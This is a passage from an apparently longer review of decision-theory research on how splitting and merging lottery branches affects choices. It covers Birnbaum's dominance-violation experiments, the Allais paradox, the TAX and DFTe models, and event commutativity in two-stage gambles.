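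Starmer and Sugden (1993) and Humphrey (1995) had already reported that splitting an outcome into branches affects choices. Luce was not convinced, because both studies used different groups of people for the merged and split versions. Birnbaum's later experiments gave both versions to the same people.

### How splitting leads people to choose a worse lottery

In 1997 Birnbaum published a method for constructing pairs of lotteries in which he predicted most people would choose the stochastically dominated option. The method starts from a lottery with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.

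1. To make a worse lottery, split the $96 branch into an 85% chance and a 5% chance, and lower the prize on the 5% branch to $90. This gives ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.10).
2. To make a better lottery, split the $12 branch into two 5% chances, and raise the prize on one of them to $14. This gives ($96, 0.90; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05).

The better lottery never offers a lower chance of reaching any amount:

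| Chance of winning at least | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | 90% | 85% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $12 | 100% | 100% |

The worse lottery has two branches with high prizes and one with a low prize, while the better lottery has one with a high prize and two with low prizes. If people give weight to the branches themselves, they will prefer the worse lottery.

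Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, gave this pair and three similar ones to 100 undergraduates. On the pair above, 73 students chose the worse lottery. Over all four pairs the rate was 70%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Forty-one students chose the worse lottery all four times, compared with about 6 expected from random guessing. The students also stated how much they would pay to get their preferred lottery instead of the other one. On this pair, the average offer for the worse lottery was $9.40, counting offers for the better lottery as negative, although the worse lottery's expected value is 40 cents lower.

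A person who chooses the worse lottery must violate at least one of coalescing, monotonicity and transitivity. Coalescing is the assumption that splitting the starting lottery's $12 or $96 branch doesn't change the lottery's value. Monotonicity is the assumption that raising one prize and leaving everything else alone improves a lottery, so the better lottery beats the starting lottery, which beats the worse one. Transitivity then implies that the better lottery beats the worse one.

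Monotonicity is probably not the assumption that fails. The same students also faced twelve pairs in which one option was plainly better, either because a single prize was higher or because a better prize was more likely, and they chose the worse option only 4% of the time. Birnbaum reviews several attempts to find systematic violations of transitivity and finds none convincing, which leaves coalescing as the assumption most likely to fail.

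If splitting leads people to choose the worse lottery, splitting further should undo the mistake. The experimenter can list the better lottery as ($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05) and the worse one as ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.05; $12, 0.05). *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) reports four studies in which 3,440 people saw two problems in both the original and the fully split form. On average, 64.3% chose the worse lottery in the original form and 12.2% in the fully split form.

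Those studies also tested ways to display the lotteries, looking for one that would help people see which lottery was better. Some participants read the probabilities as decimals, some saw pie charts, and others saw how many tickets in an urn carried each prize. The figures below are for the $96 problem.

| How the experimenter showed the chances | Chose the worse lottery, original form | Chose the worse lottery, fully split form |
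|---|---|---|
| Decimal probabilities | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets for each prize | 71% | 6% |
| List of 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 9% |
| Chance of winning each amount or more | 80% | 18% |

Of these displays, the one showing the chance of winning each amount or more produced the most mistakes, even though participants could read the comparison that defines stochastic dominance directly from it. That display and the list of 20 prizes both seem designed to make the mistake impossible. With the list, participants can cross out equal prizes on both sides and compare the rest without arithmetic.

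In one version of the list, Birnbaum allowed at most ten prizes on a line, so the $96 prizes in each lottery took up two lines. The average error rate on the two problems fell to 53%, the lowest in the new studies. People apparently treated each line as a branch, even though the prizes were the same.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar violation in 1986, when 58% of 124 people chose a dominated lottery in a problem about drawing marbles from an urn. They attributed this to the marbles' colours, because the same colour appeared in both urns and the worse option paid more on one of those colours, so people might have thought they were comparing the same event. But the experiment changed the colours and the branches together. When Birnbaum varied them separately, the colours made almost no difference. In the original form, about 75% of participants chose the worse lottery with matching colours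 and 74% with different ones, compared with 15% and 17% in the fully split form.

Lack of money at stake does not seem to explain the results either. In each of the 2004 studies, three participants played one of their chosen lotteries for real, with prizes of up to $110. Birnbaum also cites his 2003 experiment with Martin, in which participants made mistakes at about the same rate whether they had a 1-in-15 chance to play for up to $220 or no chance of payment.

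In the 2006 experiments, each person answered both forms of the $96 problem. Of 433 people, 310 chose the dominated lottery in the original form and the better one in the fully split form. Only 12 did the opposite. When Birnbaum replaced the gains with losses for another 200 people, they chose the dominated lottery about 72% of the time in the original form and 15% in the fully split form.

Full splitting may improve choices partly by helping people compare the lotteries line by line. In the fully split $96 problem, every line of the better lottery is at least as good as the corresponding line of the other, so anyone who compares lines will choose correctly, however she values each lottery separately. The same shortcut could affect the choice between A and B. But Birnbaum reports that people also violate dominance when they judge lotteries one at a time. Expected utility and rank-dependent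 utility fail whether or not people compare lines, because both imply that the description doesn't affect the choice.

Bernheim and Sprenger's proposed dislike of many-outcome lotteries cannot explain the original mistake, because both lotteries have three branches with three different prizes. The separate weights in the 1979 formula can explain it. With the standard parameters and without the merging assumption, the formula values the worse lottery at 44.9 and the better one at 42.0. When both lotteries are fully split, it values them at 45.5 and 46.1, so it also predicts the switch. Its failure on A and B and its absurd values for lotteries with many similar prizes count against it. The Allais problem is another test of the formula.

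### Taking the Allais problem apart

The common consequence problem combines two changes that experimenters can test separately. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, illustrate this with small prizes. A person first chooses between

- a 20% chance of $40, otherwise $2
- a 10% chance of $98, otherwise $2

and then between

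- an 80% chance of $98, otherwise $40
- a 90% chance of $98, otherwise $2

Both options in the first choice contain an 80% chance of $2. In the second choice, this shared part pays $98 instead. The Allais pattern is to take the 10% chance of $98 in the first choice and the option with $40 as its worst outcome in the second. Three steps lead from one choice to the other:

1. Split the branches so that they have equal probabilities in the two lotteries: ($40, 0.1; $40, 0.1; $2, 0.8) and ($98, 0.1; $2, 0.1; $2, 0.8).
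2. Change the shared 80% branch from $2 to $98: ($98, 0.8; $40, 0.1; $40, 0.1) and ($98, 0.8; $98, 0.1; $2, 0.1).
3. Merge the branches with equal prizes: ($98, 0.8; $40, 0.2) and ($98, 0.9; $2, 0.1).

Coalescing is the assumption that people's preferences don't change when a branch is split into several with the same outcome, or when such branches are merged. If two lotteries share a branch with the same outcome and probability, restricted branch independence means that replacing that outcome with another in both lotteries doesn't change which one people prefer. Someone whose preferences are transitive and satisfy both assumptions cannot show the Allais pattern.

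Birnbaum classifies the competing theories by which of the two assumptions they keep:

| | Restricted branch independence holds | Restricted branch independence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coalescing holds | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility, cumulative prospect theory |
| Coalescing can fail | 1979 prospect theory without its merging assumption | Configural weight models, such as Birnbaum's TAX |

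The theories therefore make different predictions about choices between the split lotteries in steps 1 and 2. Under cumulative prospect theory, the Allais pattern comes entirely from changing the shared branch, so it should be just as strong in the split lotteries. Under the 1979 formula, it comes entirely from splitting and merging, so it should disappear. In configural weight models, a branch's weight can depend on its rank among the branches as presented, and with their usual parameters these models predict that the pattern will reverse.

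Splitting and merging branches can produce the Allais pattern on their own if Birnbaum is right about their effects. Splitting the $40 prize in the first step improves the first lottery, because $40 is its best outcome, while splitting the $2 outcome makes the second lottery worse. By the last step, $40 is the first lottery's worst outcome, so merging its two $40 branches improves it again, while merging the two $98 branches makes the second lottery worse. All four changes favour the first lottery, so someone who first preferred the 10% chance of $98 may end up preferring the lottery with $40.

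The experiments contradict cumulative prospect theory. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox. In Birnbaum's 2004 studies, people tended to switch in the direction opposite to the paradox. Participants chose between two lotteries that shared an 80% branch. The safer lottery also had a 10% chance of $44 and a 10% chance of $40, while the riskier one had a 10% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $10. With its usual weighting function, cumulative prospect theory predicts the Allais pattern, in which people switch from the riskier lottery to the safer one when the shared branch goes from $2 to $110. In the experiment, 649 people switched that way and 984 switched from safer to riskier. A second problem gave a smaller imbalance in the same direction, 782 against 916.

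It is less certain whether a reversed pattern remains after splitting. Birnbaum and Schmidt ran a 2009 experiment with Schneider and found that, after allowing for random error in people's answers, splitting greatly reduced the violations of independence and left only minimal or unsystematic ones. They ran the 2010 study to check this, using six choices in both forms, but found a reversed pattern after allowing for error. The disagreement matters for the 1979 formula, which requires that no systematic pattern remain. It does not help cumulative prospect theory, which cannot explain why splitting changes the choices at all.

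### An independent replication

Most of these experiments came from Birnbaum and his collaborators and used a few problems designed for the purpose. Kellen and colleagues tested whether the effects would hold across a large and varied set. In their study, 55 people at the University of Basel each made 313 choices between lotteries, with prizes and losses of up to 1,000 Swiss francs, and received a small payment that depended on their choices. Each lottery appeared as a pie chart in which equal amounts had the same colour, so a split lottery looked almost identical to a merged one.

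With $8 in place of $7 in lottery B, splitting still reversed the majority choice, and the share choosing A fell from 62% to 29%. Since the same people answered both problems, at least 33% of them must have switched.

On the $96 dominance problem, 78% chose the worse lottery. When the experimenters multiplied all the prizes by 1.5, 71% did. Only 11% chose the better lottery both times. The participants were paying attention, though. Nobody chose the worse lottery when it had a 25% chance of $96 instead of 85%, and a 70% chance of $12. In another problem where one option was plainly better, only 7% chose the worse one. Even with parameters fitted to each participant, cumulative prospect theory predicted a nearly even split on the original dominance problem.

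In another pair of choices, 29% chose the first lottery, ($110, 0.8; $44, 0.1; $40, 0.1), over the second, ($110, 0.8; $96, 0.1; $10, 0.1). When Kellen and colleagues changed only the shared top prize, from $110 to $96, 69% chose the first lottery. Under rank-dependent utility, an 80% chance of the best prize contributes w(0.8) times that prize's utility to both lotteries, so lowering the prize in both should not change anyone's preference. But the change made two branches of the second lottery pay $96, and the experimenters merged them into a single 90% chance, while the first lottery kept its three branches.

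### Where the effect is weak or absent

Some experiments have found little or no effect of splitting. Kellen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Erev, Ert, Plonsky, Cohen and Cohen, who tried to reproduce many well-known patterns of risky choice together and found no effect of splitting. The large effects above may therefore not appear in every set of problems. Birnbaum's problems split a good outcome in one lottery and a bad outcome in the other, so both changes push people in the same direction. On his account, splitting similar outcomes on both sides should have a much smaller effect. However, the Basel replication makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a product of short experiments with a few unusual choices.

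Experience with such choices may also reduce the effects. Kellen and colleagues note that a 2015 study by Birnbaum and Schmidt found fewer violations among more experienced participants. Education seems to help a little too. In the late 1990s, Birnbaum recruited 1,224 people online with methods meant to reach the highly educated. Of these, 58% chose the worse lottery in the $96 problem, compared with 73% of undergraduates in his laboratory. In a similar problem, the figures were 46% and 64%.

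Violations of dominance should be rare outside problems designed to produce them. Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch lotteries on a computer, and in a third of the pairs one lottery dominated the other. His TAX model, which correctly predicted the mistakes in the $96 problem, implied a violation in fewer than 2 cases per 10,000.

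## How do configural weight models explain the effects of splitting?

Configural weight models explain the effects of splitting by giving each branch its own weight, so an outcome usually gets more total weight when it is split across two branches than when it is on one. A lottery's value is a weighted average over its branches. Each branch's weight depends on its probability and on how its outcome ranks among the outcomes of the branches the person sees.

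Birnbaum proposed such models in the 1970s, before cumulative prospect theory, and applied them to judgments of people as well as lotteries. When people hear that someone is "phony and understanding", they rate that person low rather than neutral, as if the bad trait counted for more than the good one. The same idea can explain why most people take $45 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing, even if utility is linear. If the worse outcome has twice the weight of the better one, the flip is then worth only $33.

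### The TAX formula

The main configural weight model is TAX, the transfer of attention exchange model. Each branch starts with a weight t(p) that depends only on its probability p. Some of this weight then moves from branches with better outcomes to branches with worse ones. Birnbaum interprets this shift as people giving extra attention to the bad outcomes, which leaves less for the good ones.

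Take a lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and z with probability r, where x > y > z ≥ 0. Its value is

TAX(L) = [A·u(x) + B·u(y) + C·u(z)] / (A + B + C)

with the weights

A = t(p) − (2δ/4)·t(p)

B = t(q) + (δ/4)·t(p) − (δ/4)·t(q)

C = t(r) + (δ/4)·t(p) + (δ/4)·t(q)

The transfer parameter δ controls how much weight moves between branches. In a three-branch lottery, δ/4 of the best branch's starting weight moves to each of the two branches below it, and δ/4 of the middle branch's starting weight moves to the worst. With n branches the fraction is δ/(n + 1), so it is δ/3 for two branches. The transfers don't change the total weight, so A + B + C always equals t(p) + t(q) + t(r).

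Birnbaum's standard parameters are t(p) = p^0.7, u(x) = x and δ = 1. They are rough values from earlier studies, not chosen to best fit any one experiment, and are meant for students choosing between small positive prizes. He notes that utility should be concave when prizes cover a wide range. If t(p) = p and δ = 0, TAX becomes expected utility.

### Working through the dominance problem

In the $96 problem, most people choose the stochastically dominated lottery. The table shows how TAX weights the two lotteries with the standard parameters.

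| Branch | Starting weight t(p) | Weight after transfers | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery: $96, 90% | 0.929 | 0.464 | 39.5% |
| Better lottery: $14, 5% | 0.123 | 0.324 | 27.6% |
| Better lottery: $12, 5% | 0.123 | 0.386 | 32.8% |
| Worse lottery: $96, 85% | 0.892 | 0.446 | 36.7% |
| Worse lottery: $90, 5% | 0.123 | 0.315 | 25.9% |
| Worse lottery: $12, 10% | 0.200 | 0.453 | 37.3% |

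For example, the $14 branch starts with 0.123, gains 0.232 from the $96 branch and loses 0.031 to the $12 branch, which leaves 0.324. Multiplying each prize by its share gives the values of the lotteries:

- better lottery: 37.96 + 3.87 + 3.94 ≈ 45.8
- worse lottery: 35.26 + 23.35 + 4.48 ≈ 63.1

Birnbaum (2004) gives these values for the model in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*. The middle branch has only a 5% chance in each lottery, but it gets more than a quarter of the total weight. It pays $14 in the better lottery and $90 in the worse one, which is more than enough to explain the 17-point gap.

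When the experimenter splits both lotteries fully, each has branches of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The weights are then the same for both and only the prizes differ, so the better lottery must have the higher value. The model's values are 53.1 for the better lottery and 51.4 for the other, so it predicts that most people will now choose the better one.

### Where the splitting effect comes from

Birnbaum attributes the splitting effect to the shape of t. The function p^0.7 is concave, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. A 10% branch has a starting weight of 0.200, while two 5% branches have 0.123 each, or 0.246 together. Splitting any branch therefore increases the total starting weight of its outcome. TAX is an average, so extra weight on the best outcome raises a lottery's value, and extra weight on the worst outcome lowers it.

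But the transfers also produce a splitting effect, even if t(p) = p. Suppose δ = 1 and a lottery has one good branch and one bad branch. The good branch keeps two thirds of its starting weight. If the experimenter splits the bad branch in two, the good branch passes a quarter of its weight to each part and keeps only half. If the experimenter splits the good branch instead, each part passes a quarter of its weight to the bad branch. Weight that moves between the two good parts stays on the same prize, so the good prize keeps three quarters.

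Changing one feature at a time shows how much each contributes to the $96 problem:

| Version of the model | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| t(p) = p, no transfers (expected value) | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| t(p) = p^0.7, no transfers | 78.6 | 81.6 |
| t(p) = p, δ = 1 | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| t(p) = p^0.7, δ = 1 (standard TAX) | 45.8 | 63.1 |

The concavity of t alone makes the worse lottery more valuable, but only by 3 points. With the standard parameters, most of the gap comes from the transfers, though the evidence for large transfers is weaker than the evidence for a concave t.

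### Other choices that TAX predicts

TAX also predicts the reversal in the choice between lottery A (an 85% chance of $100, otherwise $50) and lottery B (a 95% chance of $100, otherwise $7). Before the split, the standard parameters give A a value of 75.7 and B a value of 62.0. After the experimenter splits A's $50 branch and B's $100 branch, A's value is 68.4 and B's is 69.7.

In the small-prize version of the Allais problem, the model predicts the Allais pattern when the branches are merged and the opposite pattern when they are split:

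| Choice | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of $40 or 10% chance of $98, otherwise $2 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| The same choice, split | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| 80% chance of $98, otherwise $40, or 90% chance of $98, otherwise $2 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| The same choice, split | 59.8 | 62.5 |

One option in Allais's first choice problem was a sure thing, which has only one branch. Weber points out that the sure thing therefore has no weight to transfer, while the risky option shifts weight from its top prize to its worst outcome.

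The opposite pattern in the split lotteries comes from a violation of restricted branch independence. Kellen and colleagues describe a test of this principle by Birnbaum and Chavez, in which two lotteries had a 50% chance of the same prize. The safer one also had a 25% chance of $44 and a 25% chance of $40, and the riskier one had a 25% chance of $98 and a 25% chance of $10. Most people chose the safer lottery when the shared prize was $5 and the riskier one when it was $111.

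When the shared prize is $5, the two lotteries differ on their best and middle branches, and TAX gives the middle branch twice the weight of the best. When the shared prize is $111, they differ on their middle and worst branches, and the worst branch gets only 1.4 times the weight of the middle. The worse of the two prizes that differ therefore counts for relatively less when the shared prize is $111. TAX gives the safer lottery a value of 20.0 and the riskier one 19.2 when the shared prize is $5, and 57.2 and 60.7 when it is $111, so it predicts a switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one. Cumulative prospect theory with its usual weighting function predicts the opposite switch.

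Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, made the two theories disagree in another way. He asked students to choose between two urns of 100 tickets:

- R: 60 tickets pay $92, 10 pay $90 and 30 pay $7
- S: 80 tickets pay $66, 10 pay $8 and 10 pay $7

and then between

- R′: 70 tickets pay $92, 20 pay $8 and 10 pay $7
- S′: 70 tickets pay $66, 10 pay $63 and 20 pay $7

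R′ is better than R, because some prizes are higher and none is lower, and S′ is worse than S. Anyone who prefers R to S should therefore prefer R′ to S′, and every rank-dependent theory implies this. But the change also moves the extra branch from the high prizes to the low prizes in the first urn, and does the reverse in the second. TAX values R at 49.6 and S at 27.4, but R′ at 32.8 and S′ at 39.4, so it predicts that people will switch to the second urn even though it has become worse. Birnbaum counts the study's results as further evidence against cumulative prospect theory.

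### Other models in which splitting matters

An earlier configural model, the rank-affected multiplicative model (RAM), multiplies a branch's starting weight by a number that depends on its rank. Birnbaum usually uses 1 for the best branch, 2 for the second best, and so on, then divides by the total so that the weights add to 1. With t(p) = p^0.7 and linear utility, RAM gives the worse lottery in the $96 problem a value of 66.2 and the better one 62.9.

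*Three new tests of independence that differentiate models of risky decision making* (Birnbaum, 2005) presents three tests to separate the models. RAM implies that people should pass all three, while TAX allows them to fail one. *Independence Properties Vis-À-Vis Several Utility Representations* (Marley and Luce, 2005) concludes that TAX is the better model overall.

Gains decomposition utility starts from a different idea. It assumes that people think of a lottery with three branches as two lotteries in a row. In the $96 problem, the better lottery first gives a 5% chance of $12 and a 95% chance of playing on. Someone who plays on then has a chance of 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%, of winning $96, and otherwise wins $14. The person values each stage with the rank-dependent formula for two outcomes. If the weights depend only on the probabilities at each stage, the values are

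- weight of the best outcome: w(p/(p + q)) × w(p + q)
- weight of the middle outcome: [1 − w(p/(p + q))] × w(p + q)
- weight of the worst outcome: 1 − w(p + q)

With the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, multiplying the two stage weights gives a different result from weighting the overall probability, so the first weight does not equal w(p) as it would in rank-dependent utility. The $96 prize in the better lottery gets a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.712. With their utility function as well, the better lottery is worth 38.3 and the worse one 41.6, so gains decomposition also predicts the mistake of choosing the worse one. It also predicts the reversal between A and B, because A's value falls from 48.4 to 46.0 after the split, while B's stays at 46.8.

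B stays the same because the split affects only its best outcome. Splitting that outcome creates a last stage with two equal prizes, so their weights make no difference. TAX predicts that splitting the best outcome makes a lottery more attractive. Kellen and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, which favours TAX over this version of gains decomposition. A version that removed the best outcome first would be unaffected by splitting the worst outcome.

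A third explanation comes from decision field theory, in which a person repeatedly imagines one outcome from each lottery and adds the difference in their utilities to a running total. She chooses when the total reaches a threshold. In the original theory (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993), how often people imagine an outcome is proportional to its probability, so they tend to choose the lottery with the higher expected utility.

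Bhatia proposed an extension in 2014, which Kellen and colleagues call DFTe. With probability s the person samples according to the stated probabilities, and with probability 1 − s she forgets them and samples every branch equally often. In a lottery with n branches, a branch with probability p has the weight

s·p + (1 − s)/n

If s = 0.7 and the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the weights are 0.355, 0.285, 0.215 and 0.145. As in prospect theory, unlikely outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little, but the model produces this pattern without a curved weighting function and without ranking the outcomes.

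In DFTe, splitting matters because a person who ignores probabilities is more likely to imagine an outcome that appears on two branches. Kellen and colleagues calculate the value of lottery A with s = 0.7 and u(x) = x^0.7. The value is 22.66 in the merged form, falls to 22.17 when the $50 branch is split and rises to 23.14 when the $100 branch is split. With the same parameters, the worse lottery in the $96 problem has a higher value (21.1) than the better one (19.4).

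### Which model predicts choices best?

Marley and Luce (2005) compared expected utility, rank-dependent utility, gains decomposition and TAX against many independence properties. They reported "a sharp rejection" of the first two and "no clear choice" between gains decomposition and TAX. Luce and Marley (2005), in *Ranked additive utility representations of gambles*, likewise judged rank-dependent models "very likely excluded" because coalescing fails. They listed eight properties that could distinguish gains decomposition from TAX, but there was little data on them. They knew of no experiment that had tested gains decomposition by itself.

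Much of the evidence available to Marley and Luce came from direct choices between lotteries. They warn that people seem to simplify lotteries when comparing them side by side, whereas all of these theories describe how a person values a single lottery. They suggest asking people for the sure amount that is as good as each lottery, but different ways of finding that amount give different answers.

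In their Basel experiment, Kellen and colleagues fitted expected utility, cumulative prospect theory, TAX and DFTe separately to each of the 55 participants' choices. They compared the models using Bayes factors, which favour models that make the observed choices likely and penalise models flexible enough to fit almost any choices. Expected utility was not the best model for any participant. DFTe beat both TAX and cumulative prospect theory for 44 participants (80%), and TAX beat cumulative prospect theory for 49 (89%).

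The difference was largest in the problems designed to test cumulative prospect theory. Across those problems, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed shares of choices was 0.10 for cumulative prospect theory, 0.69 for TAX and 0.67 for DFTe. Even so, TAX and DFTe underestimated the size of the effects:

| Choice | Observed | Cumulative prospect theory | TAX | DFTe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
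| A over B, merged | 62% | 56% | 62% | 71% |
| A over B, split | 29% | 56% | 49% | 52% |
| Better lottery in the $96 problem | 22% | 51% | 34% | 30% |

The evidence that DFTe outperforms TAX is weaker than the evidence against cumulative prospect theory. When Kellen and colleagues used another standard measure with a milder penalty for flexibility, DFTe beat TAX for 67% of participants. They also included no tests of restricted branch independence. DFTe implies that changing a branch shared by two gambles should not change which gamble a person is more likely to choose, so it cannot explain Birnbaum and Chavez's result or the reversed Allais pattern that Birnbaum and Schmidt found in split lotteries. Assuming that people imagine the worse outcomes slightly more often when they ignore probabilities would fix this problem, but it would also make DFTe more flexible and could reduce its lead.

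The comparison did not include gains decomposition, so it doesn't resolve the question that Marley and Luce left open. It also used only 313 problems, a tiny sample of all possible lotteries. A different selection could change the ranking of DFTe and TAX, since each is known to perform well on particular kinds of problems.

### How much weight really moves?

The weakest part of TAX is the transfer parameter. Its standard value is 1, but in the Basel experiment the average estimate was −0.12 for lotteries with only gains, which means almost no transfer, and 0.26 for lotteries with both gains and losses. To check whether their set of problems could detect transfers, Kellen and colleagues simulated people with a transfer parameter of 1 and ran the same analysis. They recovered a median estimate of 1.01, so the low estimates are unlikely to be a statistical accident.

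With almost no transfer, the effects of splitting in gains have to come from the function t being concave. The Basel estimates do make it concave, with an exponent of 0.66, but TAX can then no longer explain violations of restricted branch independence. Kellen and colleagues note that their estimates do not reproduce Birnbaum and Chavez's result, which had been one of the reasons for setting the transfer parameter to 1.

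Bernheim and Sprenger's test of rank dependence also counts against large transfers. When X rises in their illustrative lottery and the $20 goes from being the best outcome to the middle one, its weight relative to the $10 rises from 0.32 to 0.68 under standard TAX. The equalizing reduction should therefore more than double, but in their experiment it hardly changed. This result fits DFTe, while Birnbaum and Chavez's result fits TAX with large transfers. Neither model explains both results, unless people treat shared branches differently in the two tasks.

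The standard parameters also give very low prices for likely gains. TAX gives a price of about $59 for a 95% chance of $100, while the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued it at $78. For a 5% chance of $100, TAX gives about $7.50, and the median student said $14. The parameters are better at predicting which of two similar lotteries most people will choose than at predicting what a lottery is worth to them.

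Losses create another difficulty. Birnbaum's rule moves weight towards the smaller losses when a lottery contains no gains, but towards the worst outcome when it contains a gain. Kellen and colleagues consider a lottery with an 85% chance of losing $96 and 5% chances of losing $14, losing $12 and getting nothing. With the standard parameters, its value is about −33. Replacing the zero with a $5 gain can only make the lottery better, but it reverses the direction of the transfers and the value drops to about −76. Using separate parameters for gains, losses and mixed lotteries can avoid this problem, but makes the model more complicated.

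A more general version of TAX avoids these errors by allowing almost any transfers. Marley and Luce proved that it can represent every theory in which a lottery's value is a weighted average whose weights depend on the ranked branches, including RAM. Kellen and colleagues know of no observation that could refute this general version, so the successes and failures of TAX are evidence only about the specific formula.

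### Why cumulative prospect theory remains popular

Most researchers who fit cumulative prospect theory use lotteries with only two branches, where its worst failures cannot appear. Kellen and colleagues reanalysed a 2008 experiment by Rieskamp in which 30 people each made 180 choices of this kind. The rank correlation between predicted and observed choices was 0.89 for cumulative prospect theory and 0.91 for both TAX and DFTe. These results alone give little reason to give up a familiar theory. The fitted models do differ when applied to new problems, where TAX and DFTe predict the direction of Birnbaum's effects but underestimate their size.

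Cumulative prospect theory also has a well-understood set of axioms, as do expected utility and gains decomposition. Marley and Luce noted that Birnbaum had stated his models only as formulas, so a theorist could not say exactly which patterns of preference they require. Many economists regard it as a virtue that cumulative prospect theory rules out violations of stochastic dominance. But the basic versions of TAX and cumulative prospect theory have the same number of parameters, as Birnbaum points out, so cumulative prospect theory has no advantage in simplicity.

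Like TAX, cumulative prospect theory has unstable parameters. Its parameter γ equals 1 when people take probabilities at face value. For gains, the average estimate of γ was 0.98 in Rieskamp's data and 0.84 in Basel, compared with 0.61 in the 1992 experiment. Kellen and colleagues cite work by Stewart, Reimers and Harris showing that the choice of lotteries used in an experiment can drastically change the estimated utility and weighting functions.

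Researchers can interpret the same choice differently depending on which model they use. Many people refuse a coin flip to win or lose $100. Under cumulative prospect theory, this is evidence of loss aversion. Under TAX, they refuse because they give extra weight to the worse outcome. That weighting would also lead them to take a sure $60 over a coin flip between $100 and $20, even though neither option involves a loss.

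## Does the order of chance events matter to people?

When people put a price on a gamble that depends on two events, they seem mostly to ignore which event comes first, but when they have to choose between the two orders, they often prefer one. The experiments are few and small, so the question is unsettled. There is stronger evidence that people violate expected utility by not multiplying the probabilities of the two events.

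### Two orders for one gamble

The ticket described earlier pays $100 if a coin lands heads and a die shows six. The organiser can toss the coin first and roll the die only after heads, or roll the die first and toss the coin only after a six. Event commutativity requires the two versions to be worth the same.

Rank-dependent utility gives values to one-stage lotteries, so applying it to this ticket requires a further assumption. The usual one is that people work backwards, replacing the second stage with an equally good sure amount and then valuing the first stage as an ordinary lottery.

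Let the ticket pay x if two independent events C and D both occur, and y otherwise, where x is better than y. W(C) is the weight that the person gives to C. If C comes first and occurs, she plays for D, which is worth

W(D)u(x) + [1 − W(D)]u(y)

If C does not occur, she gets y. The value of the whole ticket is therefore

W(C){W(D)u(x) + [1 − W(D)]u(y)} + [1 − W(C)]u(y) = W(C)W(D)u(x) + [1 − W(C)W(D)]u(y)

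If D comes first, the same steps give W(D)W(C) instead of W(C)W(D), and the value doesn't change. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function, heads has a weight of 0.421 and a six has a weight of 0.239, so the $100 gets a weight of 0.100 in either order. The weights are different when x is worse than y, as with a loss that happens only if two things go wrong, but they still multiply, so the order still doesn't matter.

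### Ignoring order without multiplying probabilities

Someone who works backwards can ignore the order of events and still violate expected utility. Suppose she follows the 1992 weighting and utility functions and has a ticket that pays $100 if two coins both land heads. She gives each flip a weight of 0.421, so the prize has a weight of 0.421 × 0.421, or 0.177. In a single draw with a 25% chance of $100, the prize has a weight of 0.291. The two flips are therefore worth about $14 to her and the single draw about $25, although the chance of winning is the same.

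A weighting function of the form w(p) = pᵏ would close this gap, because pᵏ × qᵏ = (pq)ᵏ, but it would open another if the ticket paid when at least one of the two coins landed heads. With k = 2, the single-draw version has a 75% chance of winning and a weight of 0.75², or 0.563. In the two-stage version, she wins on the first coin with a weight of 0.5², or 0.25. The remaining weight of 0.75 goes to playing on, where the second coin also wins with a weight of 0.25, so the total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.438.

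Only w(p) = p removes all such gaps. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) shows more generally that, given continuity, working backwards (which Segal calls compound independence) and reducing compound lotteries to one stage together imply expected utility. Either assumption alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries.

In the common ratio problem, the second pair of options is a one-in-four chance of playing for the first pair. Someone who works backwards with the 1992 parameters values a 25% chance of playing for a sure 3,000 at 334, and a 25% chance of playing for the 80% chance of 4,000 at 261, so she keeps to the safe option. But if the experimenter describes the second option as a 20% chance of 4,000, its value rises to 386 and she switches. Luce argued in 1990 that experimenters had demonstrated Allais's paradox only with one-stage lotteries.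 He took the paradox to refute the combination of working backwards and reduction, and argued for giving up reduction. He thought the little evidence from experiments that kept both stages visible supported working backwards.

Wakker (2000) is less confident. In *Luce's Paradigm for Decision under Uncertainty*, a review of a book by Luce, he points out that working backwards combines two principles about decisions over time: people ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and they carry out the plans they made at the start. He cites experiments by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) and by Busemeyer and colleagues (2000) as evidence that both principles are problematic. If people don't work backwards, the derivation above would no longer apply, so a preference for one order over another would not refute rank-dependent utility for one-stage lotteries.

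### What event commutativity implies about theories of choice

Luce and Narens showed in 1985 that event commutativity comes close to implying rank-dependent utility for lotteries with two outcomes. They assumed that preferences are transitive, that improving an outcome improves a gamble, and that a gamble paying the same amount whatever happens is worth that amount. By adding event commutativity and some technical assumptions, they derived a weighted average of the two outcomes' utilities, with weights that depend on which outcome is better. This result was one reason Luce was interested in the property. In *Where Does Subjective Expected Utility Fail Descriptively?* (Luce, 1992), he concluded that event commutativity was one of only three equivalences between descriptions that people might respect, and the other two are almost trivial.

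The result depends on a narrow definition of equivalence, as a change to the example shows. In the original game, if the first coin lands heads, a second coin decides whether a person gets $100 or nothing. If the first lands tails, she gets $40 and the game ends. The organiser could instead toss the $100-or-nothing coin first, then toss the other coin to decide whether she gets that result or the $40. She receives each amount under the same conditions as before. But with the 1992 parameters, working backwards gives values of about $38 for the original order and $35 for the new one.

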